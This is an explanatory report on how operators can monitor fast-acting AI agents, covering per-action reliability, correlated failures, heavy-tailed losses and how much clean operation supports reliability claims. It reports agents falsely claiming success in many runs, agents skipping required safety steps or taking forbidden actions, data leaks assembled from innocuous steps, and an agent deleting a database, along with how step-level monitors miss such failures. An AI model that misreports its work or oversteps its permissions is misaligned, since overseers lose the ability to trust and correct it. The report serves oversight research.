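# Monitoring the reliability of AI agents that act fast with few human checks

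## What monitoring a fast agent involves

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it change things outside the conversation. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, lists running code, calling outside software services and sending messages to other agents as typical uses. Monitoring an agent means finding out whether its actions are acceptable, preferably early enough to stop the ones that are not. A chatbot user reads the answer before deciding what to do with it, but an agent has often acted before anyone reads anything, and it may take many more actions while the reader is still on the first. Operators therefore have to choose which actions to check, based on how reliable they believe each one to be.

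### Actions, trajectories and speed

An action is one step by which an agent affects or queries the world, such as a command, a file change or a call to an outside service. After each action, the environment returns a result, such as the contents of a file or an error message, and the model chooses its next action based on the task and everything that has happened so far. The full sequence of actions on one task is called a trajectory. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, write it as a list of pairs, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), ..., (aₙ, oₙ), where each a is an action and each o is the resulting observation. Because each action depends on the list so far, an early mistake can affect every later action.

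One person can follow a short trajectory step by step. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran a Claude model 357 times on simulated office and computing tasks, and its trajectories averaged 8.3 steps. Agents in commercial use work on longer tasks and can start subagents that work in parallel. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that intermediate actions and outputs now arrive faster than users can meaningfully review them. They also argue that to judge one step, an approver has to keep in mind the agent's plan, the current state of the work and what the agent did earlier. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic as its models produced more code.

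Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that directly edit files, run code or execute transactions rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). Meanwhile, many users have stopped approving steps. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, newer users let every action through automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%.

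Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents and each takes 1,000 actions a day. That makes one million actions a day, or between 11 and 12 every second. If a reviewer needed ten seconds to judge an action, judging them all would take about 2,800 hours, a full working day for nearly 350 people. In ten seconds, a reviewer can read a short command but can rarely find out what it would do.

### One action, one task, one day

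People use "reliable" for several different quantities. Per-action reliability is the probability that a single action does not fail, under a stated definition of failure. Task reliability is the probability that a whole trajectory ends acceptably. For a fleet of agents, an operator cares about how many failures occur in a day and how much that number varies from day to day.

Suppose that one action in 10,000 fails and that failures are independent. A task of 50 actions then has about a 0.5% chance of containing at least one failure, and an operator whose agents take a million actions a day gets about 100 failures daily. A success rate of 99.99% per action can therefore make monitoring seem less necessary than the daily total suggests. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because agents that share a model, an input or a blind spot tend to fail together (correlated failures). An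 average of 100 failures a day could consist of many days with few failures and one with thousands.

Moving from actions to tasks also requires a counting rule. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a strict rule that counts a trajectory as unsafe if any executed action breaks a safety criterion. Actions that the agent proposed but did not carry out do not count. This rule suits a study of safety violations but would be too harsh as a measure of ordinary success, since an agent can mistype a command, read the error message and try again without causing harm.

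It can also be too lenient, because a trajectory can fail even when every action in it looks fine. Dhodapkar and Pishori give the example of an agent that leaks data through a series of ordinary office tasks, by reading a confidential file, writing a summary and emailing the summary to an outsider. Feng and colleagues describe failures by omission. In one case, an agent added a "Remember me" option to a backup program's login and passed the functional tests, but never wrote the server-side check that rejects expired sessions, so an old session cookie still worked after it should have expired.

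Omissions of this kind were common in their data, which covered runs by GLM-5.3, an open-weight language model, that passed the functional tests of a coding benchmark. In 56.92% of these runs the agent left out a required safety step, and in 30.00% it took a forbidden action (a run could show both). Another AI model assigned those labels, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Someone who inspects actions one at a time will miss a step that the agent skipped. Multiplying per-action reliabilities therefore gives only the chance that no action failed, and the task can still go wrong because of an omission.

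All of these quantities depend on what counts as a failure. Suppose the agents take a million actions in one day. They make 10,000 harmless slips, such as searching the wrong folder. They break a rule 100 times without lasting effect, for instance by opening a file outside their authorised scope, and once they delete records that have no backup. An operator could honestly report any of three figures for per-action reliability: about 99% if every slip counts, about 99.99% if only broken rules and worse count, or 99.9999% if only irreversible damage counts.

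Published criteria differ in whether they judge an action by the agent's conduct or by its possible consequences. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains models to judge agents' steps, treats an action as unsafe when, among other things, it exceeds the authorised scope, relies on untrusted information or materially advances a harmful workflow. This definition applies regardless of the damage that follows. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* instead ranks actions by their stakes and by how easily someone can reverse them, and lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. In the rest of this report, a consequential failure is one whose harm is large or permanent, however rarely it happens.

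### Where a check can sit

Operators can limit an agent before it starts, check an action before it takes effect, review what the agent has done, or watch the whole system, and most combine these methods. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) set constraints in advance, follow the work as it happens and inspect the results afterwards. They adjust the combination according to risk, trust and time pressure.

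Permissions determine which files, accounts and tools an agent can reach. They barely slow the agent's actions and, where they work, block everything outside the boundary they set. They offer no protection inside it, so an agent allowed to edit a database can still edit the wrong table. Srikumar and Nguyen object that such constraints assume an operator can predict the failures. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) nonetheless places most emphasis on the stage before the agent begins. It argues that reacting to an agent's behaviour has structural limits, whether people react to single outputs or to aggregated patterns, and that the person in charge should set rules, values and conditions for escalation in advance.

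A check before execution is a review that must finish before the action takes effect. The reviewer may be a person, a second AI model or a fixed rule. Only this kind of check lets a reviewer examine the particular action and still prevent all of its harm. It delays the agent, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes reducing the delay by suspending only the steps that need the held action's output and letting the agent carry on with the rest. The protection depends on what the reviewer sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out.

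A reviewer who checks an agent's work after execution can see the result and the surrounding trajectory, and so may spot the leaked summary or the missing security check. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for early warning, notes that evaluations of single steps ignore how risk builds up, while evaluations of whole trajectories usually arrive after the sequence has ended. Whether late review still helps depends on what the agent did. A faulty edit to a draft is easy to reverse, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) observes that a checkpoint placed after a payment, a sent message or a changed record comes too late. Rolling a system back requires a known safe state to return to, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that there may be none after irreversible actions.

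System-level monitoring means watching totals, rates and patterns across many actions or agents instead of judging each action. An operator might track spending, error counts or deletions per minute. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests unusual behaviour and accumulating cost as signals to bring in a person. System-level monitoring can reveal patterns that a reviewer of single actions would miss, such as 1,000 agents each making one odd but permitted request to the same outside address. Operators can also add an automatic stop, a preset limit that halts or slows an agent without waiting for a person. Because a pattern becomes visible only after several events, this monitoring can stop a harmful action from being repeated but generally cannot prevent the first occurrence.

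Designers appear to have written more publicly about recording what agents do than about stopping them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers and documents about agent systems and found clear descriptions of monitoring records in 37, of where checkpoints are placed in six, and of recovery in two. They chose the documents for their detail and could assess only what those documents disclosed, so the systems may well have controls that the documents don't mention.

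### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

Every reviewer, human or automated, makes two kinds of error. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks or flags. For example, Dhodapkar and Pishori's test used whole trajectories instead of single actions. Of the 72 trajectories, 38 contained a violation and 34 were safe. An AI judge that looked at one step at a time, with no memory of earlier steps, missed 18 of the 38 trajectories with violations, a false negative rate of 47%. It also flagged 13 of the 34 safe ones, a false positive rate of 38%.

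Showing the judge the three most recent actions raised detection from 52.6% to 57.9%, but false alarms also rose, to 47.1%. The researchers' own monitor did far better, catching 36 of the 38 violations with four false alarms. It keeps a running record of the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful tool it has used and whether anyone could undo its work. The comparison is biased toward this monitor because it uses largely the same rules that produced the labels. Those rules also ignore the content of an email, so an agent that carefully removed the confidential parts before sending could still count as a violator. Some of the judge's apparent misses may therefore be disagreements about what counts as a violation.

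More than half of those test trajectories were bad, whereas nearly all actions in the million-action fleet are harmless. A false positive rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day in that fleet. That many alarms can cause approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many requests for approval.

### The proposal and the worry

If nearly every action is right, a person who checks each one spends nearly all of the day confirming correct work. This uses up the attention that a rare dangerous case would need, and it costs money. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times column by an officer of the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The case for moving oversight to the system is that an operator would do better to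 assume that individual actions are reliable, watch how the whole system behaves and step in when something looks wrong.

Anthropic concludes that effective oversight requires people to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring them to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. The company sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but it can point to experienced users, who approve actions automatically more often and also interrupt more often. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, likewise thinks that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that human approval of each action becomes impossible as chains of actions grow longer, and proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that have shown they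 are reliable.

However, the Singapore document still ties human decisions to the risk and reversibility of each action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and sends high-impact or irreversible ones to people. Watching only the aggregate goes further than either document proposes.

The worry about the stronger proposal is that a single action can do serious damage. Willison gives the examples of an agent deleting the wrong files or clearing a production database, and in one incident an agent deleted a database in nine seconds. A success rate gives every failure the same weight, however much harm it does. Among a day's million actions, such a deletion lowers the rate by 0.0001 percentage points, the same as a misspelt search.

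In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, Claude judged about 0.8% to be irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the share could be quite different in a bank or a hospital. At the same rate, the operator's million actions a day would include about 8,000 irreversible ones. If one in 10,000 of those went wrong, the operator would have about four irreversible mistakes every five days. Many might be no worse than a misdirected email, but the average error rate wouldn't show which ones were more serious.

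## What a per-action success rate implies over many actions

The estimate of four irreversible mistakes every five days came from multiplying a failure rate by a number of actions. If each action succeeds with probability p and an agent takes n actions, the expected number of failures is n(1 − p). This average holds even when failures are related. Calculating the chance of a run with no failures requires stronger assumptions. If every action succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, two actions both succeed with probability p × p, and n actions all succeed with probability pⁿ.

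| Per-action reliability | Expected failures in 1,000 actions | Chance that 1,000 actions are flawless | Expected failures in a million actions | Chance that a million actions are flawless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 | 36.8% | 1,000 | practically zero |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90.5% | 100 | practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 0.001 | 99.9% | 1 | 36.8% |

If each action succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n actions all succeed is pⁿ. At 99.9% reliability, nearly two in three runs of 1,000 actions contain a failure. At 99.99%, only about one in ten does, but a fleet that takes a million actions a day has almost no chance of a day without failures. When failures are rare, pⁿ is close to e^(−n(1−p)), so the chance of no failures is about 37% whenever the expected number of failures is one. To have an even chance of a day without failures, the fleet would need a failure rate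 of about one in 1.4 million actions.

If failures were independent, the daily count would also be predictable. With an average of 100 failures, the standard deviation would be about 10, and nearly every day would have between 70 and 130. A day with 200 failures would be strong evidence that something had changed. System-level monitoring works best under these conditions.

### Unequal steps and related failures

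The formula is still fairly accurate when some actions in a run are more likely to fail than others. If 990 of an agent's 1,000 actions never fail and the other ten each fail 10% of the time, the average failure rate is still 0.1%. The chance of a flawless run is then 35%, close to the 37% that the formula gives.

Differences between tasks have a larger effect. If half of the tasks are so easy that no action fails, and actions in the other half fail at a rate of 0.2%, the average is again 0.1%. But 57% of runs now have no failures, because the failures are concentrated in the hard half. An operator who knows only the average would overestimate how many runs contain a failure and underestimate how many failures the bad runs contain. The same happens when one mistake leads to others, for example when an agent misreads a folder name and then sends 20 commands to the wrong place.

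Data from self-driving cars can be used to test whether failures are independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a survey of how established engineering methods apply to AI, analyses 479 occasions on which test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. After adjustment for mileage and a monthly trend, Waymo's counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and Pony AI's about three times as much. The counts for Cruise and Zoox varied roughly as expected. Changes in routes or in the fleet could explain the excess, so it does not show that one failure caused another. But an operator who assumed independence would still have been too confident about the trend, because Waymo's apparent improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for the extra variation.

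### Ord's half-life model

The compounding formula also works with time in place of actions. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing (a constant hazard, in survival analysis) during each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

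The data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Kwa and colleagues at METR, which measures what AI agents can do. They ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly technical, and compared the agents' success with the time people needed to complete the tasks. They estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 59 minutes. Ord drew exponential curves over the results for six agents and judged, without a formal comparison, that they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, even though his have one adjustable parameter and METR's have two.

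If the constant-hazard model is right, an agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, determines its success rate at every other length. The agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 99% on tasks about one-seventieth as long, and 99.9% on tasks about one-seven-hundredth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, those lengths would be 19 minutes, 51 seconds and 5 seconds, respectively. METR's estimate for 80% was 15 minutes. Across models, METR's 50% horizons were four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, while the model predicts a ratio of about three. METR had too few tasks to measure success rates as high as 95% with confidence.

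People did not fit the constant-hazard model either. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours, but with a constant hazard the 12-hour rate would be 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that figure halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of every 1.5 hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

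Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, e^(−(t/s)^k), in which s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls during a task when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. He found k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Persuaded by this, Ord withdrew the constant half-life in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

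If the hazard falls as a task goes on, an agent with a given half-life fails more often on short tasks than it would under a constant hazard. With k at 0.6, an agent with a half-life of one hour would reach 99% success only on tasks of about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that their estimates of the task length for 99% success differ by a factor of 20. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to distinguish the two curves at failure rates near 0.01%.

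The value of k may also reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks rather than what happens during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on hard tasks and 100 minutes on easy ones, and the two kinds are equally common at every length. It then succeeds on 72% of 10-minute tasks and 25% of 100-minute tasks. Extrapolating from the first figure with a constant hazard would give under 4% for the second, so the hazard appears to fall even though it is constant in every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

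Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that even a perfectly measured Weibull or METR-style curve cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs can help, because two runs of the same task will tend to end alike if most of the variation is between tasks. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. The evidence pointed to a rising hazard for five leading models in the older of two data releases, but in the newer release this result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had timed. Zhao also assumes that a long task behaves like a shorter one continued, which cannot be tested with METR's data.

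Ord's model remains a useful approximation for tasks about as long as those an agent completes half the time. An operator who needs a 99.99% success rate per action cannot derive that figure from the model. The model also counts a task as failed only if the final result is wrong, so it leaves out harmful actions taken on the way to a correct result.

### Detecting and undoing errors

The compounding formula counts every failure as final, but agents and reviewers can correct some of them. If an action fails with probability e, agents or reviewers notice a share d of failures in time, and they can undo a share u of those, the effective failure rate is e(1 − du). With a failure rate of 0.1% and 90% of failures both noticed and undone, the effective rate is 0.01%. The chance of having no uncorrected failures after 1,000 actions then rises from 37% to 90%, even though the agent's first attempts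 are no more reliable.

For an irreversible action, u is zero, so the effective rate stays at e no matter how good detection is. If 0.1% of all actions fail on the million-action day, when about 8,000 actions are irreversible, there are 992 reversible failures and eight irreversible ones. Repairing 99% of the reversible failures leaves ten, which reduces the total from 1,000 to 18. The operator's success rate improves greatly, but the eight irreversible failures remain and now make up nearly half the total.

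*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) builds this difference into a formal set of rules for agents. An agent may break a soft rule if it recovers within a set number of steps, but breaking a hard rule even once counts as a breach.

Detection is uncertain, especially if it depends on the agent noticing its own mistakes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared 16 models on matched tasks with and without hazards such as faulty tools and planted instructions. Without the hazards, agents falsely claimed success in 27.4% of runs. With several hazards together, they did so in 61.4%, and they reported success in most runs that ended in a wrong state. When only tool faults were added, agents mishandled them in about half of the runs. Some of these errors did no harm, for instance when an agent repeated a request and the application refused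 the duplicate, but a payment service that accepted the duplicate would pay twice.

### Failures that arrive together

Two operators can average one failure a day in different ways. One might have a single failure every day, while the other has 1,000 failures on one day in every 1,000 and none on the rest. If each failure costs $1,000, the first operator loses $1,000 a day and the second loses $1 million in a single day.

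The first operator can have somebody repair each failure and look for common causes over time. An automatic stop that halts the agents after 20 failures in a day would never trigger for this operator. For the second operator, the same stop could prevent 980 of the 1,000 failures, as long as they come one after another and not all within a second. The second operator also needs enough money in reserve to survive the bad day, and past experience may give no warning of it. If each day has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being such a day, there is a 69% chance that a whole year passes without one, and the operator's record for that year would show no failures.

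Failures can arrive together even when the agents decide independently. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model in which several firms depend on one software service, and a single agent can disrupt it for all of them. If incidents arrive at random at an average of m a day and each disrupts the service with probability s, the chance of at least one disruption in a day is 1 − e^(−sm). With an average of 100 incidents a day and a 1 in 10,000 chance that each disrupts the service, that chance is about 1% in a day and 97% over a year.

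Agents that share a model have a more direct reason to fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 6,000 tasks to a pair of agents running the same small model, with one agent handing its work to the other. They scored the results with fixed rules rather than a judging model, which could have added its own errors. One agent failed on 39.4% of tasks and the other on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both failed on nine in ten.

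Both agents succeeded on 59.7% of the tasks, compared with the 38% expected if their results were independent. This correlation makes all the agents more likely to succeed together than pⁿ predicts, but it also makes one agent much less useful for catching the other's mistakes, because the second agent is usually wrong in the same cases.

Some of the joint failures may have come from the handover, since bad work from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But the pattern also appeared in tests where the agents never saw each other's output, so the handover cannot be the whole explanation. Replacing one agent's model with a different one reduced the association but left it strong, and choosing a model from another company did not consistently reduce it further. These agents failed on more than a third of their tasks, so the findings may not apply to failures that occur once in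 10,000 actions.

Other studies suggest that changing the model helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten forecasting agents using the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

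*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such comparisons depend on what one would expect from independent models. If two models both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will agree more often than the simple formula predicts, even without a shared flaw. Correlation alone is therefore not enough to infer one. But an operator who wants a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes has the same problem with or without a shared flaw, because the second agent still fails on the hard cases.

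### Counting the cost of each failure

So far every failure has counted equally. To estimate risk, an operator has to multiply the rate of each kind of failure by its loss and add up the results:

Risk = Σ (rate × loss)

In the million-action day, slips that happen once in 1,000 actions and cost $1 each add up to $1,000. A failure that happens once in a million actions and costs $500,000 adds $500,000 a day on average, which is 99.8% of the expected loss. Eliminating all of the slips would raise the success rate from 99.8999% to 99.9999% but reduce the expected loss by only 0.2%. The success rate would barely change if the operator eliminated the rare failure instead, even though doing so would remove nearly all of the expected loss.

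Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations, R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]. In the same example, the probability is about 0.1% and the average severity is about $500, which again gives roughly $501,000 for a million actions. The average is enough to calculate the expected loss, but an operator who planned for $500 failures would be planning for the wrong size, because no failure in the example costs close to that amount.

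For this reason the survey treats safety as several measurements: how often violations occur, how severe they are, and what share the controls block before they have an outside effect. It recommends tracking missed high-severity actions and the time needed to detect and contain a failure. It also advises keeping irreversible actions behind a gate until field use has shown that the controls work. For the self-driving data, Pan and colleagues warn against pooling collisions with the much more common exits from autonomous mode unless the analysis explicitly models severity.

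They also describe heavy-tailed severity as common among AI agents, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Outsiders cannot yet check this properly because, according to the survey, no field repository records agents' failures alongside how much the agents were used.

### When the average loss is a poor guide

A loss distribution is heavy-tailed when very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A common example is a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to x^(−α). If α is 0.7, losses ten times as large are only about five times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds roughly twice as much to the total as the one before. If losses have no upper limit, the average is infinite whenever α is 1 or less. Real losses do have a limit, such as everything a company owns, so their average is finite, but it depends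 mainly on where that limit is.

An average can be far from the typical case, as it is for losses from cyber incidents. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) examined losses between 2008 and 2020 and found that the mean was about 160 times the median and higher than 90% of the individual losses. Only 0.17% of events cost more than $1 billion.

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of personal identities lost per data breach. With that exponent, a record ten times as long would contain about 27 times as many lost identities, even if breaches happened at the same rate. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight banking business lines. Six of the eight banking estimates were below 1, but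 only two significantly so.

The evidence for AI agents is much thinner. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, reports signs that incidents per unit of use are falling while the largest losses are growing. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control extreme risks. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records and found actual harm in 81 of the 336 cases in which a generative AI agent had acted. It cautions that this 24% share depends on which events were collected, and that the registry cannot support estimates of failure rates. The case for expecting heavy tails therefore rests largely on the similarity between agents' failures and measured cyber and banking losses.

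If agents' losses follow such a pattern, a success rate is a poor measure of them. Suppose that the smallest failure costs $1, α is 0.7, and limits on the agents' permissions cap the loss from any one action at $1 million. At 99.99% reliability, the million-action fleet has 100 failures a day. Half of these cost less than $2.70, but the average is about $208. About one failure in 16,000 reaches the cap, so a million-dollar loss would occur about every five months on average. Lowering the cap to $1,000 would reduce the average loss to about $24 without changing the success rate.

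## How much clean operation justifies assuming high reliability

If a million-dollar loss occurs every five months on average, about four months in five will have no such loss. After a month without one, an operator therefore has to ask how high a failure rate is consistent with that record.

### The rule of three

If an agent takes n actions without a consequential failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, assumes that the actions are independent, that each has the same probability p of a consequential failure, and that the reviewer catches every failure. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, the conventional cutoff. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

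To claim fewer than one consequential failure per million actions, an operator needs about three million actions without one. A fleet taking a million actions a day would collect them in three days, but at a rate of one in a million it would still average one consequential failure a day. Claiming fewer than one a year takes about 1.1 billion clean actions, or three years of operation. In general, the clean period must be about three times as long as the interval between failures that the operator wants to claim.

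Even very reliable agents can fail this test. An agent that fails once in ten million actions is ten times better than the claim requires, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million. An operator who plans to tolerate one failure needs about 4.7 million actions. Restarting the count after each failure, without fixing anything, makes the test meaningless. A fleet that fails once per million actions would take about 19 million actions on average to complete a clean run of three million, so it would typically pass in under three weeks.

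*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to check results repeatedly without this problem. The method bounds the probability that the next input will produce a failure not seen before, updates the bound as test results come in, and ends testing once the bound is low enough. It limits the chance of stopping too early. Without further assumptions, no useful bound could be fixed in advance, because a system might have so many rare failures that most remain unseen.

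### Missed failures, new conditions and related actions

Reviewers miss some failures. If they detect only a fraction r of them, the chance of detecting none in n actions is (1 − rp)ⁿ, and the upper bound on the failure rate p becomes 3/(rn). The AI judge in Dhodapkar and Pishori's test caught 53% of the trajectories with violations. A reviewer who caught the same share of dangerous actions would need to see 5.7 million apparently clean actions instead of three million. Likewise, a record without alerts, such as OpenAI's record of no top-severity ones, bounds only the rate of failures that would have raised an alert.

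Operators rarely know r well, especially for severe failures, because they have few examples to measure it on. *READY or Not* (2026), which assesses whether business agents are ready for deployment, shows how a calculation can omit this uncertainty. Its method lets the agent handle cases above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to people. It calculates an exact 95% lower bound on the agent's success rate for the cases it handles, but assumes a success rate for the people, with no uncertainty. The test set has 375 cases, so even a perfect result would leave a failure rate of 0.8% possible.

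A large number of clean actions may also provide little evidence about the actions that matter most. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, three million clean actions include 24,000 irreversible ones. The upper bound on the failure rate for irreversible actions is then one in 8,000. The overall bound of one in a million still holds while the mix of work stays the same. But if the operator moves the agents to work with ten times as many irreversible actions, consequential failures could become ten times as common.

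A new model, prompt, tool or type of task can make the old record irrelevant. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be much less reliable at one site than at another. They also warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so confidence in the fix has to come from another long period without failures. An operator who replaces the model every six weeks never has a record of more than 42 million actions with the current one. If every action were clean and perfectly checked, that record would support a claim of one failure in 14 million actions, or about one every two weeks.

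The evidence is weaker still when the outcomes of actions are correlated. Suppose the three million actions belong to 60,000 tasks of 50 actions each. If all the actions in a task succeed or fail together, the operator has only 60,000 independent observations and a bound of one in 20,000. For weaker correlations, survey statisticians divide n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of actions per task and ρ is the correlation between two actions in the same task. With ρ at 0.1, the three million actions count as about 510,000 independent ones, which gives a bound of roughly one in 170,000.

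Some causes of failure, such as a faulty update, affect the whole fleet at once. For these, three clean days count as only three observations, which rule out only a daily probability of failure above 63%. Showing that such failures happen on fewer than one day in 1,000 would take 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years.

How much a clean record shows also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, so a clean record means the agent never succeeded. The evaluator starts the agent at each of four milestones, and it fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the evaluator can claim with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within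 169 attempts at a milestone. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts. Both results assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test cannot check this.

### Ultra-high reliability and the limits of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable because it gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft meets the requirement would take three billion hours of clean operation, or more than 340,000 years of continuous operation.

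Butler and Finelli (1993) reach the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a computer that may fail in at most one of a billion ten-hour flights. At that failure rate, testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 per flight, so to meet this limit it could fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion.

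Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. They start from a prior that represents ignorance about the failure rate and find that, after a clean period of length t₀, the probability of lasting a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. After three million clean actions, the fleet would still have a 25% chance of a consequential failure during the next day.

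Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each causes fewer failures. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program and estimated that it would need 23 fixes to meet the aviation target, and that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

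Both papers also reject the shortcut of running separately written versions and multiplying their failure probabilities, because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, as the paired agents did in Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment.

Regulators have nonetheless had to approve software without such proof. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, but *Design for Validation* quotes the authority's head of avionics conceding that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

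*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

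A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At the human fatality rate, those miles would include about 96 deaths. A large deployment produces evidence quickly by exposing the public to the risk being measured. In the same discussion, Strigini (2025) noted that RAND's calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it don't change, which is hard to maintain for 14 years.

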